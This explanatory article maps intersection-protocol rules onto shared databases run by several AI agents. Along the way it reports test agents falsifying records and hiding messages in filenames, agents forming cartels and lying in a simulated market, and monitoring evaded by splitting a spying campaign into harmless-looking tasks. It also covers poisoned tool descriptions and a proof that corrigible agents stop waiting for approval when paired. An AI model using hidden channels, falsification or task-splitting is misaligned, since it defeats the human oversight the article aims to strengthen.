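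METR had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, though all the examples METR found were small tests. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct, which could take weeks or months.

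Both groups of AI agents were being tested, not working for customers. They were asked to break into computer systems with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and Anderson adds that OpenAI had also disabled its monitoring. The incidents show that agents can coordinate in this way on real systems, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

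## Which lessons carry over from intersections to AI agents

The agents that OpenAI meant to isolate invented holds, vetoes and signed messages, which resemble parts of an intersection protocol, but nothing forced any agent to respect them. Intersection research suggests six rules for a more reliable protocol, and an everyday case shows how well each one carries over to AI agents.

Suppose a haulier, a supplier and a retailer share a database of deliveries to one warehouse. Each company runs an AI agent that can change the records. A program called the gatekeeper controls access to the database, as an intersection manager controls access to a crossing. A human editor at the warehouse also corrects records by hand. One morning, a message to the haulier's agent gets lost, and the supplier's agent deliberately gives false information.

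### Act only on a received permission that expires

A car that needs permission to enter the crossing stays out if the message granting it is lost, and the reserved space becomes free when the reservation expires, without another message. Both rules also work for the database. Suppose the haulier's agent asks to move delivery 17 from Tuesday to Wednesday. The gatekeeper reserves the record for 60 seconds and sends permission, but the message never arrives. The agent changes nothing, and the record becomes free again after a minute.

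However, a language model may take a long time to use a permission after receiving it. If the agent sends its change 75 seconds after receiving permission, the retailer's agent may have edited the record in the meantime, and the late change would overwrite that edit. The gatekeeper therefore has to check the permission again when the change arrives. Software engineers often number permissions in order, so that a database can reject any change with a lower number than the last one it accepted.

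This second check also makes permissions easier to revoke than at a crossing. An intersection manager can't physically stop a car, but a gatekeeper can refuse a change even if the agent never learned that its permission had ended. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a case without this check. A company lets its agent spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent looked up its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. Reid and colleagues recommend checking an agent's authority at every privileged action.

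The editor, like a human driver, sends no request. If the editor opens delivery 17 at nine o'clock and saves it twenty minutes later, the save could overwrite any changes the agents made to it in between. The editing software therefore has to request permission on the editor's behalf and warn the editor if the record has changed since it was opened.

This rule carries over well, and it works better for a database than for a road as long as every change passes through the gatekeeper. It does not protect against an agent that gets in another way, such as with a stolen password.

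### Choose a safe default for silence

When messages stop, a car outside the crossing can wait, but an agent may be halfway through a task. Suppose the retailer's agent is moving 40 pallets from Tuesday's delivery to Wednesday's. If it stops after subtracting them from one record and before adding them to the other, the 40 pallets disappear from the database. Databases prevent this with transactions, which apply either all the steps of a change or none.

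A transaction can't undo anything outside the database. If the haulier's agent has sent out a lorry, cancelling the record leaves the lorry driving to a warehouse that no longer expects it. Reid and colleagues point out that a company cannot reverse a commitment on its own once another company has acted on it. Stopping an agent may not stop its work, because other agents it started can keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal to those agents and giving every agent a time limit.

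Waiting can also harm others, as when stalled robotaxis delayed ambulances. "Stop" is therefore a poor general default for software, and designers have to choose a default for each step. Before anything has left the database, the agent can undo its change and release the record. After that, it may be safer to keep the commitment and alert a named person. A cooling-off period before a deal takes effect allows more time to undo a change, but makes every deal slower. If the editor goes to lunch with a record open, the software can save the draft separately and release the record.

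The principle of deciding in advance what to do when no message arrives carries over to AI agents, but the default used at intersections often doesn't. Some tasks may have no safe default, and an agent should not begin those unless a person is available.

### Use few message types on a channel that people can monitor

A form with fixed fields makes missing information visible. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent in ordinary sentences for a flight to Sydney, but doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the two empty fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

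Forms do not prevent every misunderstanding. The supplier's agent might enter "03-07-2026" and "18" for a coffee delivery, meaning 18 crates on 3 July, while the retailer's agent reads 18 bags on 7 March. Both entries are valid, so the gatekeeper accepts them. The companies also need to agree on what each field means and test their agents together.

Monitoring carries over less well. A car can signal by radio or by how it moves, and physics limits both. A software agent can signal through anything it can write and another agent can read. According to Anderson, OpenAI's agents put messages in filenames. In the delivery database, two agents could agree that a time of 09:03 instead of 09:00 means "leave Wednesday to me", and the editor would see only an odd delivery time.

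Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit channel for communicating with each other.

Closer monitoring could make hidden signals more likely if developers also train agents to score well with the monitor. An agent might then learn to conceal its plans instead of dropping them, so the Australian report advises developers to keep monitors' scores out of the training reward. It also suggests rephrasing messages before delivery, which blocks many hidden signals but not all.

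Fixed messages are worth adopting to prevent honest mistakes, but they are only a partial defence against agents that have something to hide. Limiting where agents can write probably matters as much as limiting what they can write.

### Let each agent check claims by its own means

Suppose the supplier's agent is trying to get Tuesday's slot, so it falsely tells the haulier's agent that the retailer has cancelled delivery 17. At a crossing, a car could check another car's false position report against its own camera. The haulier's agent can check the database, but the supplier's agent may have written a cancellation note there too.

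Records are much easier to fake than a car in front of a camera, and agents can create false evidence by accident. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment called AI Village, in which an OpenAI model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another company's model looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

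A second agent's opinion is also weaker evidence than a second sensor if both agents make the same mistakes. The Australian report cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four choices, they would do so by chance about 33 per cent of the time.

The haulier's agent should instead check a source that the supplier's agent cannot change, such as the retailer's order system. The database can help by recording who wrote each entry and on what evidence. If no independent source is available, the agent can ask the editor to phone the retailer. The rule holds for AI agents only when they can reach evidence outside the liar's control. Cars get much of that evidence from their sensors, but a designer has to give AI agents access to it.

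### Tie identity to something costly to copy

Sensors can expose a fake car, but a fake software agent can do everything a real one can. The supplier could start 20 agents that all confirm the false cancellation and each ask for a delivery slot. This would give the supplier 20 votes and 20 places in the queue if the gatekeeper counts agents, but only one of each if it counts companies that have signed a contract and paid a deposit.

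Large numbers of agents can already belong to relatively few people. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Some of those people may have had honest reasons to run several agents.

The report recommends linking every agent to a person or organisation that must answer for it. This also makes penalties possible, since a fine may matter to the company behind an agent, though not to the agent itself. For the open internet, proposals include digital credentials that anyone can verify, and a limit of one basic credential per person. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, began issuing security certificates.

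Without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has been revoked, so current systems make credentials expire quickly. Reid and colleagues note that short lifetimes suit long-running agents badly. An agent that loses its identity may have to stop everything it is doing, whereas losing a 60-second permission only means repeating one request.

Costly identities can also exclude small, honest participants and expose private information. Some credentials reduce the privacy problem by proving a single fact, such as that a buyer has enough money, without revealing the account balance. No credential proves that its holder is telling the truth. At intersections, some signed messages contained false positions.

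This rule is practical now for a group of companies with contracts, and it matters more for them than for cars. Among strangers on the internet, it depends on institutions that nobody has built yet.

### Size human help for simultaneous demand

Suppose a software update swaps the day and month in the delivery dates, and 300 records become doubtful at once. If the agents send the editor a separate question about each record and each answer takes three minutes, the editor needs 15 hours to answer them all. San Francisco's blackout overloaded Waymo's human assistants in much the same way.

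Hiring enough people for the worst day would leave most of them idle on ordinary days. But overloading a few people is dangerous, because reviewers who face constant requests start to approve them by reflex. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum workload for each reviewer, above which the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

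The software could group the 300 questions by cause, so the editor would only have to correct the date format once. It could also pause the agents, since they wouldn't block a road as stopped cars do. Deliveries would still be late, and the editor might need to answer a few urgent questions individually.

It therefore makes more sense to limit the number of active AI agents to suit the available staff than to add staff to suit the agents. This works only if the agents ask for help. OpenAI's agents never did, so no number of staff waiting for questions would have been enough.

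### Different aims and identical copies

All six rules work more easily when participants share at least one aim. A car that sends false information to gain priority risks being hit, but the supplier's agent could ruin the retailer's records without harming itself.

AI agents can also share an aim that harms others. If the haulier's and supplier's agents both profit when delivery slots are scarce, they might book every slot early and release a few at a high price. They would have permission for each booking, use the correct forms and give their real identities. None of the six rules would stop them, because the customers they harm take no part in the protocol. The companies would need a separate rule against hoarding and somebody to enforce it.

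Developers cannot easily solve this problem by training agents to be more cooperative or more suspicious. Anderson warns that agents trained to defer to a group may join it in doing harm. When Anthropic instead trained Claude to resist hostile agents and run a business, the model lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in a simulated market. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out this training.

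Identical copies tend to act alike, which adds a further difficulty because the haulier, the supplier and the retailer may all have unknowingly bought agents based on the same model. Reid and colleagues describe how this could upset a market. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next one.

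Robotaxis from one company also share software, so they differ from AI agents here only in degree. But a faulty car affects the roads it is driving on, while copies of an AI agent can make the same mistake in many companies within seconds. Delays between a decision and its effect would give people time to react. A mix of models would help too, although the agents that searched for the imaginary contact list came from more than one company.

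### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that an agent that waits for human approval when alone can stop waiting when another agent is present. They call an agent corrigible if it prefers waiting for approval over acting directly or switching itself off.

Their model extends one by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, in which a single agent doesn't know whether its action will help or harm. If the human always chose correctly, waiting would be at least as good as acting, because the human would block only harmful actions. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the agent waits only when it is uncertain enough. For beliefs that follow a bell curve, Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent waits if

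size of expected benefit or harm ≤ uncertainty² ÷ (2 × human error)

Uncertainty here is the standard deviation of the agent's estimate, and human error is a number that rises as the human's choices become more random. If both equal 1, the limit is 0.5.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total benefit is 40 per cent of the first campaign's benefit plus 60 per cent of the second's. Each agent expects a benefit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other. The table shows each agent's estimate of the total benefit, with agent 1's first.

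| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. When agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to act, with 0.41 instead of 0.39, because waiting would let the manager run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 does better by acting too, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both agents therefore launch their campaigns without approval, although each would have expected a better result if both had waited.

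The differences are small because 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining two actions. The failure cannot occur if the benefits simply add up, because the other agent's contribution is then the same whatever an agent chooses. A small bonus for running both campaigns can bring the failure back. If the bonus is 0.15, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign expects to add 0.55 once the other is running. That is above the limit, so the agent no longer waits.

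The analysis mainly covers two agents and one human overseer. The agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Communication might help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, two countries' cyber-defence systems score 6 points each if both wait and 3 each if both act, and neither gains by switching alone from either outcome. A reliable message could help those systems settle on waiting. In the advertising example, a promise to wait would not be enough, because agent 1 would still gain by breaking it.

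The haulier's and supplier's agents could face the same temptation if each expects the editor to approve only the other's change. The gatekeeper can remove this temptation by blocking unapproved changes. In the model, agents misbehave only because they can override the human.

A group of agents can also do harm that no single agent appears to be doing. Anderson describes hackers who got past Anthropic's monitoring by splitting a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. Testing each agent alone would miss this kind of harm too, and Anderson found few tests of groups in the safety documents that AI companies publish with new models.

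### What current protocols and proposals cover

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different developers give each other tasks. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates the protocol's first stable version, 1.0, to March 2026. More than 150 organisations now back it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*.

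A2A partly follows the rule of using few message types. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A standardizes tasks, messages, finished products and a card describing each agent. Agents use a short list of operations, such as sending a message, checking a task or cancelling it. An agent that gets no reply can therefore check its task's status instead of placing the same order twice. But a message may contain free text, raw data or a web link, so its meaning is much less fixed than that of a car's reservation.

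The protocol also gives agents no view of each other's tools, memory or plans, so they have to judge each other's claims from outside evidence, as cars do. Version 1.0 added signed cards, which let an agent verify another's identity. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, stresses that a card does not authorize anything. The gatekeeper's main job, checking credentials and deciding which agents to admit, is still left to whoever runs the system, outside the protocol.

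The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects agents to tools and data. An agent chooses a tool by reading its description, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which these poisoned descriptions were highly effective. They also cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that signs of AI authorship in MCP tools rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later, so agents increasingly depend on tools that other agents wrote. The Australian report recommends that publishers sign their tools and that agents treat whatever a tool returns as untrusted.

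Protocols also need somebody to enforce them. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may accept common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody has authority over all of them. An intersection with a manager resembles the first two cases, because whoever runs it can set the rules for everyone who enters. The delivery database is an example of the second, and its contract could require all six rules. On the open internet, a company can restrict its own agents or use voluntary standards, but it cannot make other agents wait for permission.

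Experience with such arrangements is limited. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few deliberately connected their agents to one another. Many systems passed a task from one agent to the next, with only one active at a time.

### Are fixed protocols too rigid for general agents?

Cars at an intersection need to settle little more than who goes where and when, so a few message types are enough. But people use general agents because nobody can list their tasks in advance. A supplier's agent might need to explain that a bridge has closed, that half a load is damaged and that a smaller lorry could come on Thursday. A form with fields for date and quantity has no place for such an explanation. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that tight restrictions limit agents to narrow, procedural work.

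Letting agents converse freely can also prevent harm. Anthropic gave agents incompatible instructions, and some of them ended their conflict by explaining the problem to each other and asking for a human. If they could only have sent "request", "confirm" and "reject", they might have kept competing for the same files.

A protocol can meet much of this objection by requiring a fixed format only for commitments. The supplier's agent may discuss the closed bridge in ordinary sentences, and the others may suggest solutions. When they agree, one of them fills in a form with the new date, quantity and vehicle. The gatekeeper treats only that form as a request to change the record, and the editor can check it without reading the whole discussion. Dresner and Stone's protocol similarly kept the manager's reasoning separate from its messages.

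Some of the objection remains. Designers have to know which actions need formal permission, and a capable agent may find one that nobody listed. Refusing every unlisted action is safer but will sometimes block a useful one. Reid and colleagues mention that agents could submit their plans for approval instead of being approved once for everything they might do. That would allow more varied work but give human reviewers more to read. For a shared database, where a wrong change can send a lorry to the wrong place, the loss of flexibility seems worth accepting. For a group of agents that can only exchange ideas, most of these restrictions would do more harm than good.
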